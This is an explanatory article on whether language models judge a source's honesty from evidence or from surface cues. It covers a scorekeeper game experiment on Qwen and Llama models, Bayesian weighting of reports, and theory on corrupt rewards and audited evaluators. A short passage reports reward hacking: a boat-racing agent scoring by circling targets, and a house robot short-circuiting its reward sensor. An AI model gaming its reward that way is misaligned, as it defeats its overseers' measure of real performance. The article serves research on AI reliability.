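# Whether language models track the honesty of information sources or only the surface pattern of their reports

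## What it means to track a source's honesty

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build these models into assistants and into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by searching the web, running software tools and exchanging messages with other programs. Much of the information these systems use comes from elsewhere, such as web pages, users' corrections, tool outputs, other models' opinions or, during training, scores that reward some answers and penalise others. Here, a source is whoever or whatever supplies a claim, and a report is a single claim. Sources make mistakes and some lie, so it matters in practice how far a model believes a source and on what grounds. Most of the experiments that address this question directly appear in preprints from 2026, many by small teams.

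*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game for language models. There are two buttons, M and W, and in each round exactly one of them is worth a point. The player never sees the points, only a scorekeeper's report. The rules guarantee that the scorekeeper is right for the first four rounds, and in those rounds M is worth the point. In round five the player presses M and the scorekeeper reports no point. In round six the player presses W and the scorekeeper reports a point. Two explanations fit these reports equally well. Either the buttons have swapped values and the scorekeeper is still truthful, or the buttons are unchanged and the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result.

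Suppose a language model plays this game and correctly concludes that the scorekeeper is lying. It could have reached that conclusion in two ways.

On the evidence hypothesis, the model estimates a source's reliability from evidence about that source, such as the accuracy of its past reports, the result of an independent check of one round, and whether its claims are consistent with each other. On the surface-cue hypothesis, the model reacts to a feature of the text that often goes with dishonesty or authority but can change while the evidence about the source stays the same. Examples include a sudden reversal, a confident style, and an impressive name. In the scorekeeper's case, a model relying on a surface cue would use a flip rule, judging the scorekeeper to be lying if the reports reversed and honest if they did not. This rule correctly identifies every scorekeeper who starts lying while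 the buttons stay the same, but it also labels every honest scorekeeper a liar when the buttons really did swap. Correct verdicts, however many there are, can't help us choose between the hypotheses if they all come from cases where the cue and the evidence agree.

A model may do some of both. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Epistemic Context Learning* for groups of cooperating models, where an agent can base its trust in its peers on their history or on superficial features of the current round. They worry that a confident but invented explanation will win out over a short, correct answer. The distinction matters most when somebody wants to be believed and shouldn't be, because anyone can write in a confident style or claim to be a doctor, but it is hard to give a long run of correct answers without knowing the subject.

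### Honesty, competence and reliability

Everyday talk of a "trustworthy" source conflates honesty, competence and reliability. A source is honest if it reports what it believes, and competent if its beliefs are true. Its reliability is the probability that its report is correct, whatever the reason. A report can therefore be honest but wrong, or dishonest but correct by accident.

For yes/no claims the relation between the three is simple. Let c be the probability that the source's own belief is correct and h the probability that it reports what it believes, and suppose that its lies fall on true and false beliefs alike. The report is then correct if the source believes the truth and speaks sincerely, or if it believes a falsehood and lies about it:

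q = c·h + (1 − c)·(1 − h)

Three different kinds of source can have the same reliability, q = 0.8. The first is always honest but mistaken one time in five (c = 0.8, h = 1). The second always knows the answer but lies one time in five (c = 1, h = 0.8). The third is mistaken four times in five and always lies (c = 0.2, h = 0). You can't distinguish these sources from a list of their right and wrong answers alone. If a source's beliefs are no better than coin flips, q is 0.5 however honest it is.

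An experiment that varies only how often a source is right measures the model's response to reliability, and most experiments do this. Zhou and colleagues pair one peer that always answers correctly with one that always answers incorrectly, which doesn't establish whether the bad peer is dishonest or incompetent. To test for honesty, an experimenter has to hold competence fixed. Nik Khah's scorekeeper sees every result, so its competence c is 1 and the formula reduces to q = h, meaning that its reliability equals its honesty. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) similarly controls for competence. It gives an agent tasks such as picking the best offer among online listings, one of which is a scam, and lets a second model advise it. The advisor always receives the correct solution, and the experiment varies only whether it is instructed to help or to mislead. Strictly,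 this isolates good or bad intent rather than honesty, since an advisor can mislead an agent with statements that are each true.

Even if only reliability matters for the next report, it is useful to track honesty and competence separately because they carry over to new situations differently. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) gives the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, but she then has a reason to mislead. An incompetent source does better on easier topics, whereas a dishonest source may be accurate for years and then lie the one time it is advantageous.

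### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* also supplies the vocabulary that much of the work on language models has borrowed. Sperber and colleagues argue that because humans depend on what others tell them, and other people's interests rarely match their own exactly, humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against accidental or deliberate misinformation. They call this capacity epistemic vigilance, and they distinguish it from distrust, describing it as the opposite of blind trust. For example, people walking down a crowded street can trust one another not to collide because each pays some attention to the others.

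Vigilance involves judging whether a speaker is competent and means to share what she knows, and also how believable the content is regardless of who asserts it. Listeners can accept a valid proof or reject a contradiction whoever asserts it. Most claims fall between these extremes, so the listener has to compare them with what she already believes, and the comparison can change her view of the source. Sperber and colleagues imagine someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that Gil is only 22. Hardly anyone qualifies as a doctor by that age, so either Gil is not a doctor or Lucy is less reliable than she seemed.

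Several of the 2026 papers apply this division to language models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) uses it to examine whether models weigh the quality of a source's evidence or its presentation. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study users who dispute a model's answer, rightly or wrongly. People, though, are an unreliable standard for comparison. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs of their faces. Judgments after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments that had no time limit. They also review research on lie detection, which finds that people are poor at spotting liars from their behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old.

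Developmental psychologists faced the two-hypothesis problem before AI researchers did. In their standard experiment, a child watches two speakers name familiar objects, one always correctly and one always incorrectly. The speakers then give different names for an object the child has never seen. By about four, children tend to side with the speaker who was right before. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, which reports three meta-analyses covering 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds, found medium-to-large effects in favour of the knowledgeable speaker.

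Children may learn more from a speaker who has named pictures correctly because they infer that she knows her words, or merely because they have come to look at her more. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) had 42 five-year-olds hear the speakers' rival names for objects before learning which speaker was accurate, so a habit of attention could not have affected what the children took in. Of the 37 who picked one object, 29 picked the one that the accurate speaker had named.

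Confidence is an even closer parallel. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, had four- and five-year-olds choose between a confident speaker and a hesitant one. With nothing else to go on, the children sided with the confident speaker on 59% of trials. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, the figure fell to 40%. In this second group, the younger half was at chance (49%) and the older half was at 32%. Most of the children could identify afterwards who had been right, so the younger ones probably remembered the speakers' records but did not reliably give them more weight than confidence.

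### How much a report should count

Judging whether a model gives a source too much or too little weight requires knowing the right weight. For a yes/no claim, probability theory gives that weight.

Suppose that a listener gives a claim probability p before the source reports on it. The source is right with probability q, and equally so whether the claim is true or false. It now reports that the claim is true. Either the claim is true and the source got it right, which has probability p·q, or the claim is false and the source got it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)·(1 − q). Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how new evidence should change a belief, puts the new odds at the ratio of the two:

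new odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The listener's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), should move by

ln(q/(1 − q))

and this shift is the same whatever the listener believed beforehand. That makes it a convenient measure: compare a model's log-odds for an answer before and after a report, and the difference is the weight that the report received.

| Reliability q | Log-odds shift after a "yes" | Belief that starts at 50% | Belief that starts at 90% |
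|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.39 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 20% | 69% |

People tend to get the bottom row wrong. A source that is right one time in five shifts a well-informed listener's belief as far as one that is right four times in five, but in the opposite direction. At the extreme, a consistent liar is as informative as a consistent truth-teller. For example, a player who knows that the scorekeeper reports the opposite of every result can reverse each report to get the true result. Only a source that is right half the time provides no information. Distrusting a source is therefore different from ignoring it, and a model that merely ignores a known liar discards evidence.

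All this depends on three conditions. There must be only two possible answers, since with four options a report known to be false still leaves three. The listener must also know whether the source tells the truth or lies. If a perfect truth-teller and a perfect liar seem equally likely, the effective reliability is 0.5 and the report should not change the listener's belief, although independently checking a single report would show which it is. Finally, the source must be equally accurate on true and false claims. If 80% of claims are true, a source that answers "yes" to everything is right 80% of the time, but its reports carry no information because it would have answered "yes" in any case.

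### Learning reliability from a track record

In ordinary life, a listener isn't told the value of q and has to estimate it. The obvious evidence is the source's track record, meaning its past reports, ideally paired with the correct answers.

Take a source that has been right in four reports out of five, and a listener who began with no idea of its reliability, so that every value of q between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. Any particular value q would produce four hits and one miss with a probability proportional to q⁴(1 − q). Weighting each value by that probability and averaging gives

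expected reliability = ∫q⁵(1 − q)dq ÷ ∫q⁴(1 − q)dq = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, k correct reports out of n give (k + 1)/(n + 2). The result, about 0.71, is lower than the raw score of 0.8 because five reports are not many: a source that flips a coin gets at least four out of five right about 19% of the time. The next report should then shift the listener's log-odds by ln(5/2), or 0.92, instead of the 1.39 that a known reliability of 0.8 would warrant. With 40 correct out of 50 the expected reliability rises to 41/52 and the shift to 1.32.

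This calculation treats the source as unchanging, so the order of hits and misses makes no difference. A single error gives 5/7 whether it came early or recently. A reversal after a run of correct reports deserves special attention only if the listener thinks the source may have changed, which the rules of the scorekeeper game allow. A listener can therefore reasonably find a reversal suspicious, but it is a mistake to conclude from suspicion alone that the source has changed when the buttons may just as well have changed.

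A well-founded estimate of a source's reliability can still turn out to be wrong. Kubsch (2026) makes this point about people who consult AI systems in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, and it applies equally to the systems themselves. Nobody can see a source's true reliability, so a listener's trust should be judged by the evidence the listener has. Trust based on good evidence is therefore sound even if the source turns out to be wrong, and a correct answer does not justify having trusted a source because it sounded confident.

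### Four tests

We can now work out what an experiment would have to show to favour the evidence hypothesis over the surface-cue hypothesis. Each of these four tests rules out a strategy that could pass the other three.

1. The verdict changes when only the evidence about the source changes. Keep every report as it was, word for word, and alter only the result of an independent check or the source's past accuracy. A model that follows the flip rule has the same reports in front of it and returns the same verdict. Where the experimenter states the reliability as a number, the test becomes stricter, because the size of the change should match the formula as well as its direction.

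2. The verdict stays put when only surface cues change. Swap the name, the writing style or the letter that stands for "honest", and nothing should happen. The test is fair only if the cue really is uninformative in the set-up. Outside the laboratory, confident speakers do tend to know somewhat more than hesitant ones, and a listener with no track record to consult does well to take that into account. The children who followed the confident speaker in the absence of any history were not being foolish.

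3. The verdict moves both towards trust and towards distrust. A model that treats every source as a suspect will catch all the liars, and its score on liars will look superb. Basta and colleagues handle this with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Let H be the rate at which a model gives way when the user is right, F the rate at which it gives way when the user is wrong, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination is z(H) − z(F). Imagine one model that gives way to 90% of correct challenges and 60% of incorrect ones, and another that gives way to 40% and 10%. The second looks far more robust, yet both score 1.03 on discrimination, and the only difference is how readily they yield. Among the seven models that Basta and colleagues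 tested, an instruction to revise answers only on verifiable evidence mostly changed the readiness to yield, and improved discrimination in just one. Pradhan and Goley describe the same danger as blanket scepticism in place of selective discernment.

4. The verdict carries over to new claims and choices. A model could compare a check with a report, announce that the two disagree, and make no further use of the fact. Nik Khah therefore introduces a fresh pair of buttons that the check never touched and asks which one pays. The evidence bears on that question only by way of the scorekeeper's honesty, and if the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice is the button that it reported as worthless. That judging and acting can come apart is clear from the experiments of Robinson and colleagues, which used six recent models on a small set of 24 tasks. Asked to rate the advised action on a scale from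 −1 to 1, every model gave harmful advice a negative average and helpful advice a positive one. Yet malicious advice cut the models' success rate by about 41 percentage points on average.

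## Why reports alone cannot expose a lying source

After rounds five and six of the scorekeeper game, two explanations fit the reports equally well, and playing more rounds doesn't help a player find out which is right. The general result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that follows its actions.

### The corrupt reward problem

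In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that may receive distorted rewards. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

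In their model, every state of the world has a true reward R between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent sees the reported reward C(R), where C is the corruption function for that state. An accurate sensor reports R unchanged, whereas the sensor in the shower reports 1 whatever R is. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment.

Their impossibility theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't rule out any assignment of true rewards or any corruption function. Under those assumptions, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

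The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, the true reward is 1 − R instead of R, and the corruption function turns any x into C(1 − x) instead of C(x). The agent then sees

C(1 − (1 − R)) = C(R)

which is exactly what it saw in the original. It therefore behaves in the same way in both, and whenever it earns R in one it earns 1 − R in the other. Over t rounds its two totals add up to t, so its average across the pair is half a point per round, whatever its strategy. Choosing at random gives the same average. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random one unless somebody makes an assumption about the corruption.

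Some assumptions are not enough to identify corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true rewards and updates by Bayes' rule. Even if the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt and that high rewards are common, its regret can still be close to the maximum, because nothing it observes identifies the corrupt states. So when a language model fails to tell an honest source from a liar, we can blame its reasoning only if it had evidence that distinguishes them.

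### Four situations and two sets of reports

Nik Khah's scorekeeper game is a small case of the corrupt reward problem. It allows only two corruption functions, since the scorekeeper either passes on each result unchanged or inverts it. After round four, the payouts may have swapped, the scorekeeper may have started lying, or both or neither may have happened.

Let x be what a button paid in the first four rounds. A swap changes its real payout from x to 1 − x, and a lie reverses the report of any result. The player reads 1 − x if exactly one of these has happened. The player reads x if neither has happened, or if both have, since the two inversions cancel. The table shows this for a player who presses M in round five and W in round six, along with the flip rule's conclusion.

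| What happened after round four | M really pays | Report for M | W really pays | Report for W | Flip rule's verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, honest scorekeeper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | honest | yes |
| Swap, lying scorekeeper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | honest | no |
| Swap, honest scorekeeper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | lying | no |
| No swap, lying scorekeeper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | lying | yes |

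The two situations without a reversal have the same reports, and so do the two with a reversal. Each forms a matched pair with different hidden causes but the same visible history. Nik Khah's software generates both members of a pair from one history and checks that the texts are identical byte for byte, apart from any added evidence, so accidental differences in wording cannot reveal the cause.

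Pressing M and W for another hundred rounds would only repeat the pattern. The game's new buttons, C and D, don't expose a lie either, even though a swap affects only M and W, because the player doesn't know which new button pays. A report that C pays could come from an honest scorekeeper when C pays or from a lying one when D pays.

The reports still carry some information. A reversal shows that exactly one of the two changes took place, and how suspicious that should make the player depends on how common each change is. Let a be the probability that the scorekeeper starts lying and b the probability that the payouts swap, and suppose that the two are independent. After a reversal, the odds that the scorekeeper is lying are

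a(1 − b) : b(1 − a)

If a swap and a lie each have a 10% probability, a reversal raises the probability of lying from 10% to 50%. If swaps happen only 1% of the time, it rises to 92%, and if they happen half the time, it stays at 10%. A flip rule can therefore work well where swaps are rare, and a model might have learned it for that reason. But the reports contain no information about how often swaps happen.

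### What a test without matched pairs would reward

The table shows that the flip rule is right whenever the payouts have not swapped and wrong otherwise, so its score on any test is the share of cases without a swap. On a balanced set, in which all four situations are equally common, it scores exactly 50% because it gets one of the two cases right in each matched pair.

An experimenter testing lie detection might well write some histories with an honest scorekeeper, create the lying versions by inverting the later reports, and leave the payouts unchanged. The flip rule would score 100% on that test, so a model that had only noticed reversals would appear to be an excellent judge of honesty. If one history in ten contained a swap, the rule would still score 90%, and a reader could easily mistake the remaining errors for noise.

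Matched pairs test for any method that uses only the reports, including the flip rule. Such a method, however sophisticated, must treat both members of a pair alike. A definite answer will be right for one and wrong for the other, and guessing also averages 50%. A score reliably above 50% on matched pairs therefore has to come from something other than the reports. A score of 50% doesn't show which shortcut a model is using, because a model that calls every scorekeeper honest also gets 50%. To find out, the experimenter has to look at the model's answers in each situation separately.

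### How one verified record settles the case

In Nik Khah's experiment, the player can check the scorekeeper's report against a verified record, an independent statement of what one round really paid. Suppose that the reports have reversed, and the record shows that M paid 0 in round five. The scorekeeper also reported 0, so it was truthful in that round. Under the rules, a scorekeeper that starts lying keeps lying on every later round, so the player can conclude that this one has not become a liar. The only remaining explanation for the reversal is that the payouts swapped.

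If the record had shown that M paid 1, the scorekeeper's report of 0 would have been a lie, and the lie would have caused the reversal while the payouts stayed the same. Comparing the report with the record also distinguishes the two cases without a reversal, where the scorekeeper reports that M paid 1. Nothing has changed if the record shows 1, but if it shows 0, the payouts have swapped and the scorekeeper is lying.

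Nik Khah balanced the histories so that the record shows 0 as often as 1 in each of the four situations, so the recorded number is useful only when a model compares it with the report. The models tested did this well when the comparison exposed a liar, but much less reliably when it showed that a scorekeeper was honest.

One check is enough to judge the whole history only because the scorekeeper's behaviour is constant. The "keeps lying" rule guarantees that a scorekeeper caught lying in round five will also lie in round six, but one that was truthful in round five might still start lying in round six. The player must therefore also assume that any lying began straight after round four. Nik Khah's question to the models includes this assumption, since it allows only two possibilities, that the source has been accurate since round five or that it has reported the opposite of every result since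 then.

Real sources are rarely completely consistent. A source that lies at random in one round out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single check, and its chance of passing every check drops below 5% only after 14 checks. If it knows in advance which rounds will be checked, it can tell the truth in those and pass every time.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a similar statistical problem, in which only a fraction of a dataset is genuine and the rest could be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. If half is genuine, the fake half can be an exact imitation shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. In many such problems, though, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly correct. A few verified data points are then enough to identify it, and the number needed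 grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Similarly, the scorekeeper's reports leave two possible explanations, and one record is enough to choose between them. However, the chosen answer can only be as accurate as the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, so the answers chosen from them with trusted data also had large errors.

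### When most of the sources are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues propose richer data as a remedy for corrupt rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it never encounters evidence against an inflated reward. The house robot would do better if it could ask a person in the kitchen how good showering really is. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a place that is certainly free of corruption or from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote must give the right answer.

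Suppose an agent can observe the rewards of two states from either one, and from both it sees that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. These values could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so an agent that knows at most one is corrupt can accept them. With the same knowledge, an agent that sees each state's reward only from inside that state can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of rewards. Extra observations are not enough without some limit on corruption, because an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every observation is consistently corrupted.

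A verified record works like an observation from a place free of corruption. Majority voting works only when most sources are reliable, and the preprint *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies what happens when most are not. In its model, an agent repeatedly meets a situation, called a context, and chooses an action. It then receives scores from a group of evaluators instead of the true reward. Each score is the true reward plus random noise and a bias that depends on the context and the action, so an evaluator can be honest about arithmetic but biased about politics. Biased evaluators may be the majority in some contexts.

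Their impossibility result uses another matched pair of worlds. Suppose two of ten evaluators prefer action A and the other eight prefer B. In one world the two are honest and A is better. In the other the eight are honest and B is better. The scores are the same in both worlds, so the agent picks A with the same probability r in each. Let Δ be the difference in value between the actions. The agent loses (1 − r)Δ per round on average in the world where A is better and rΔ in the world where B is better. The two losses add up to Δ, so in at least one world the agent loses Δ/2 or more per round for as long as it plays. Averaging the scores or taking their median can't change this.

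This argument follows the paper's introduction. The formal proof constructs its two worlds differently and doesn't work as printed. All the evaluators agree in one world and disagree in the other, so an agent could tell the worlds apart. The argument also requires that the agent doesn't know how many evaluators are honest. If it knew that the honest ones were always the minority, it could side with the two.

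Ghasemi and Crowley's way out is the audit. With a small probability in each round, the agent learns from an independent check whether its action was really good, and it compares the answer with each evaluator's score. As with a verified record, the purpose is to judge the sources, whose much more plentiful scores then do most of the teaching. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a simpler version in which every evaluator has one trust weight. After each check, the agent multiplies that weight by exp(−η × error), where η sets how harshly it punishes errors. If the truthful evaluators fit the checks better than the biased ones by an average margin γ, then after t checks the biased group's share of the total weight is at most

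(number of biased ÷ number of truthful) × exp(−ηγt)

With eight biased evaluators, two truthful ones and ηγ = 0.1, this bound falls below 3% after 50 checks.

A single weight is a poor description of an evaluator who is honest in some contexts only. The algorithm in the contextual paper therefore learns, for each evaluator, a boundary between the contexts in which to trust it and those in which not to. Over T rounds its regret is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

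√(T·V/p) + d√T + εT

where p is the probability of an audit, V measures how complicated the boundary may be, d is the number of features that describe a context, and ε is the bias that the agent tolerates in an evaluator it trusts. The first two terms grow more slowly than T, so their cost per round shrinks towards zero. Auditing four times as often halves the first term.

This guarantee also assumes that the boundary is simple enough for the algorithm to represent, that an audit identifies reliable evaluators better than chance, and, more technically, that any bias the agent fails to detect distorts its estimates. The simple boundary allows the agent to extend what it learns from the cases it has checked to those it hasn't, as the "keeps lying" rule does in the scorekeeper game.

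Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method only in simulation, with ten artificial evaluators. Two were honest, three inverted the reward in half of all contexts, and five gave nearly full marks to every action. The algorithm recovered the true rewards when it audited about one round in twenty, but failed to learn the boundaries when it audited fewer than about one in a hundred. Using the median score gave even worse results than taking the scores at face value.

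Neither the simulation nor the guarantee covers an adversary who can corrupt the audits. In the scorekeeper game, a liar who could also invert the verified record would make it match the false report, and the player again could not tell the liar from an honest scorekeeper.

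## Experiments with identical histories and one verified record

In the scorekeeper game, anyone who follows the rules can tell from a verified record whether the scorekeeper is honest. Nik Khah tested whether language models can do the same. The three large models he tested caught nearly every lying scorekeeper, but they also called many honest ones liars. The number of honest scorekeepers they misjudged depended on details of the prompt that had nothing to do with honesty.

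### Five versions of each history

The experiment uses 64 variants of the game, or worlds, each with its own button letters. The record covers round five in half of the worlds and round six in the other half. Nik Khah wrote every history in four wordings: a terse log, meeting minutes, a prose narrative and a sports commentary. Each of the four situations (swap or no swap, honest or lying scorekeeper) therefore appears in 256 texts.

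Every text ends with a question and an instruction to reply with one of two letters. The main question is whether the scorekeeper has reported each result accurately since round five or has reported the opposite. Nik Khah took the letter to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer, so the model can't write out its reasoning first and its answer involves no random sampling. The letter that means "honest" varies between worlds, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 50%.

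Each history comes in five versions:

- With the record. This is the main measurement.
- Without the record. The two members of a matched pair are now the same text, so neither answer is correct, and the model's choice shows what it assumes by default.
- With the answer printed. There is no record, but a line states whether the payouts swapped and whether the scorekeeper started lying. If a model fails here, it can't follow the task, and its other scores tell us nothing about how it judges sources.
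- With the answer printed and the record. A model that has both should do at least as well as it does with the record alone. If it does worse, something other than the record may be giving the answer away.
- With the record and a reminder. An extra rule says that in histories of this kind, payouts swap about as often as sources start lying. This tests whether models overlook the possibility of a swap.

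Nik Khah ran these prompts on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion. He excluded the 8-billion-parameter model because it gave the right verdict only 62% of the time even when the prompt contained the answer. The whole study cost $13.19 in rented computing time.

### Liars caught and honest sources accused

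The table gives each model's accuracy with the record and, in brackets, its accuracy with the answer printed instead.

| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, honest | 84.4% (100%) | 61.7% (100%) | 74.2% (96.1%) |
| Swap, honest | 75.8% (95.7%) | 41.8% (88.7%) | 52.3% (74.2%) |
| No swap, lying | 93.4% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Swap, lying | 93.8% (99.2%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (98.0%) |

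The top row should be the easiest because nothing changed after round four, the reports never reversed, and the record agrees with the scorekeeper. Qwen 72B still answered "lying" 38% of the time. It made no mistakes when the answer was printed alongside the same histories, so it could follow the task and its errors came from judging the evidence.

Nik Khah estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 64 worlds. The four wordings of each world share one history, so counting them as independent would have made the results look more certain than they are. For Qwen 72B, the interval around 61.7% runs from 52% to 71%.

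On average, accuracy was higher for lying scorekeepers than for honest ones by 13.5 percentage points in Qwen 32B, 36.3 in Llama and 48.2 in Qwen 72B. The difference increases with model size, but Nik Khah makes no claim about size because three models are too few and an earlier test of four Qwen sizes showed no steady trend.

This is a bias towards accusation. Earlier language models had the opposite bias. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that they rated 67–99% of messages as truthful.

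A model with this bias can still be good at distinguishing liars from honest sources. The measure z(H) − z(F), which Basta and colleagues used for disputed answers, separates that ability from the bias. H is how often a model answers "lying" about a liar, and F is how often it does so about an honest scorekeeper. In histories with a reversal, Qwen 32B scores 2.2 and Llama 2.7. Without a reversal, they score 2.5 and 3.3. Llama therefore seems to discriminate at least as well as Qwen 32B, and it clears fewer honest scorekeepers because it is more inclined to answer "lying". Llama's scores are imprecise because it missed only one of 256 liars in each situation, and a second miss would lower them noticeably. Qwen 72B missed none, so the formula gives it no finite score.

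The bias would still matter in practice, because most sources are probably honest. If 100 of 1,000 scorekeepers lied and the payouts never swapped, Qwen 72B would label all 100 liars dishonest, along with about 345 of the 900 honest scorekeepers. Fewer than a quarter of its "dishonest" labels would be correct.

### What remains of the flip rule

The versions without a record show how strongly the models associate a reversal with lying. The next table shows how often each model answered "lying".

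| Model | Reports reversed? | No record | Record agrees with the report | Record contradicts the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | no | 35.5% | 15.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 32B | yes | 68.8% | 24.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 72B | no | 18.8% | 38.3% | 100% |
| Qwen 72B | yes | 100% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Llama 70B | no | 15.6% | 25.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 70B | yes | 83.2% | 47.7% | 99.6% |

Without a record, Qwen 72B called the scorekeeper a liar in every history with a reversal and in only 18.8% of the others, which is close to the flip rule. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rule works well where swaps are rare. The model also wasn't necessarily certain, because only the more probable letter counts, and a model that gave lying a probability of 51% in each history with a reversal would produce the same 100%.

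With the record, the models no longer follow the flip rule. Let L₁ be how often a model answers "lying" after a reversal, and L₀ how often it does so without one. The two cases are equally common, so the model agrees with the rule in a proportion of cases equal to

½·L₁ + ½·(1 − L₀) = ½ + ½·(L₁ − L₀)

For Qwen 72B, L₁ is 79.1% and L₀ is 69.2%, which gives 55% agreement. A model that followed the flip rule would have 100% agreement, so we can exclude that rule as an explanation.

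However, the figure rules out little else. Whenever a reversal doesn't change the answers, L₁ equals L₀ and agreement is exactly 50%. This is true both of a model that uses the record perfectly and of one that calls every scorekeeper a liar. Accuracy distinguishes the two, because a model that always accuses would be right only half the time, and Qwen 72B was right 75.9% of the time. No method that uses only the reports can beat 50% on matched pairs, so the model must have used the record. But a model that uses the record and also leans towards accusation would fit both figures. The same is true for Qwen 32B, with 52.1% agreement and 86.8% accuracy, and for Llama, with 55.5% and 81.4%.

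A reversal also still affects the verdict on honest scorekeepers. Qwen 72B cleared 61.7% of them when nothing had changed and 41.8% when the payouts had swapped, a drop of 20 points. The drop was 22 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen 32B. Some of this is probably unrelated to using the record, because accuracy also fell when the prompt stated the answer, by 11 points for Qwen 72B, 4 for Qwen 32B and the same 22 for Llama. Either the reversal outweighed an explicit statement that the scorekeeper was honest, or the statement was harder to apply when the payouts had swapped, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

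In the rows without a reversal, where the record confirmed what the scorekeeper had said, accusations rose in the two larger models, from 18.8% to 38.3% in Qwen 72B and from 15.6% to 25.8% in Llama. Accusations should fall after such a confirmation, as they did in Qwen 32B.

Nik Khah found the same pattern when he added a record to prompts that already stated the answer. With no swap and an honest scorekeeper, Llama's accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 70.7%, and Qwen 72B's from 100% to 92.2%. Qwen 32B's hardly changed. In this version the record gives only the true result, so a model has to find the scorekeeper's report in the log to see that the two agree. But it doesn't need to check, because the prompt already states that the scorekeeper is honest.

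The mere presence of a check may act as a surface cue. People often check sources they already suspect, so in ordinary text checks may well appear alongside dishonesty. Nik Khah doesn't test this explanation and treats the effect as a property of particular models.

### The round, the letter and the wording

The models cleared honest scorekeepers more often when the record covered round five than when it covered round six. The choice of round should make no difference, because either record is enough to decide the case. If anything, the record for round six is stronger evidence of honesty, because a truthful report in round six clears both rounds, while a truthful report in round five is weaker evidence about round six.

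At first, Nik Khah couldn't attribute this difference to the round. In his 64 worlds, the "honest" letter always had one position in his ordered pool of letters when the record was for round five, and the other position when it was for round six. A model that responded only to the letter would have produced the same numbers as one that responded only to the round. Before writing up the results, he generated the worlds again with the letters exchanged and reran the main measurement on all three models.

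Llama's results show why both sets of worlds were necessary. When nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, Llama's accuracy in the original worlds was 93.8% with a record for round five and 54.7% with a record for round six. Comparing the two sets shows that 17.6 points of this 39.1-point difference came from the round and 21.5 from the letter. In the new worlds the two effects nearly cancel, so anyone who had tested only the new worlds would have concluded that the round made almost no difference to Llama.

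The two families respond mainly to different details:

| Model | Situation | Gain from checking round five instead of six | Gain from giving "honest" the earlier letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | No swap, honest | 23.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Qwen 32B | Swap, honest | 27.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen 72B | No swap, honest | 34.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Qwen 72B | Swap, honest | 32.8 points | 13.3 points |
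| Llama 70B | No swap, honest | 17.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Llama 70B | Swap, honest | 11.7 points | 32.0 points |

The letter effects in both Qwen models and Llama's round effect after a swap are small enough to be due to chance, but the other effects are not. Nik Khah has no explanation for why the model families differ.

The results also varied with wording. After a swap, Qwen 72B cleared 53% of honest scorekeepers in the sports commentary but only 20% in the meeting minutes. Qwen 32B cleared 41% in the minutes and 100% in the prose narrative.

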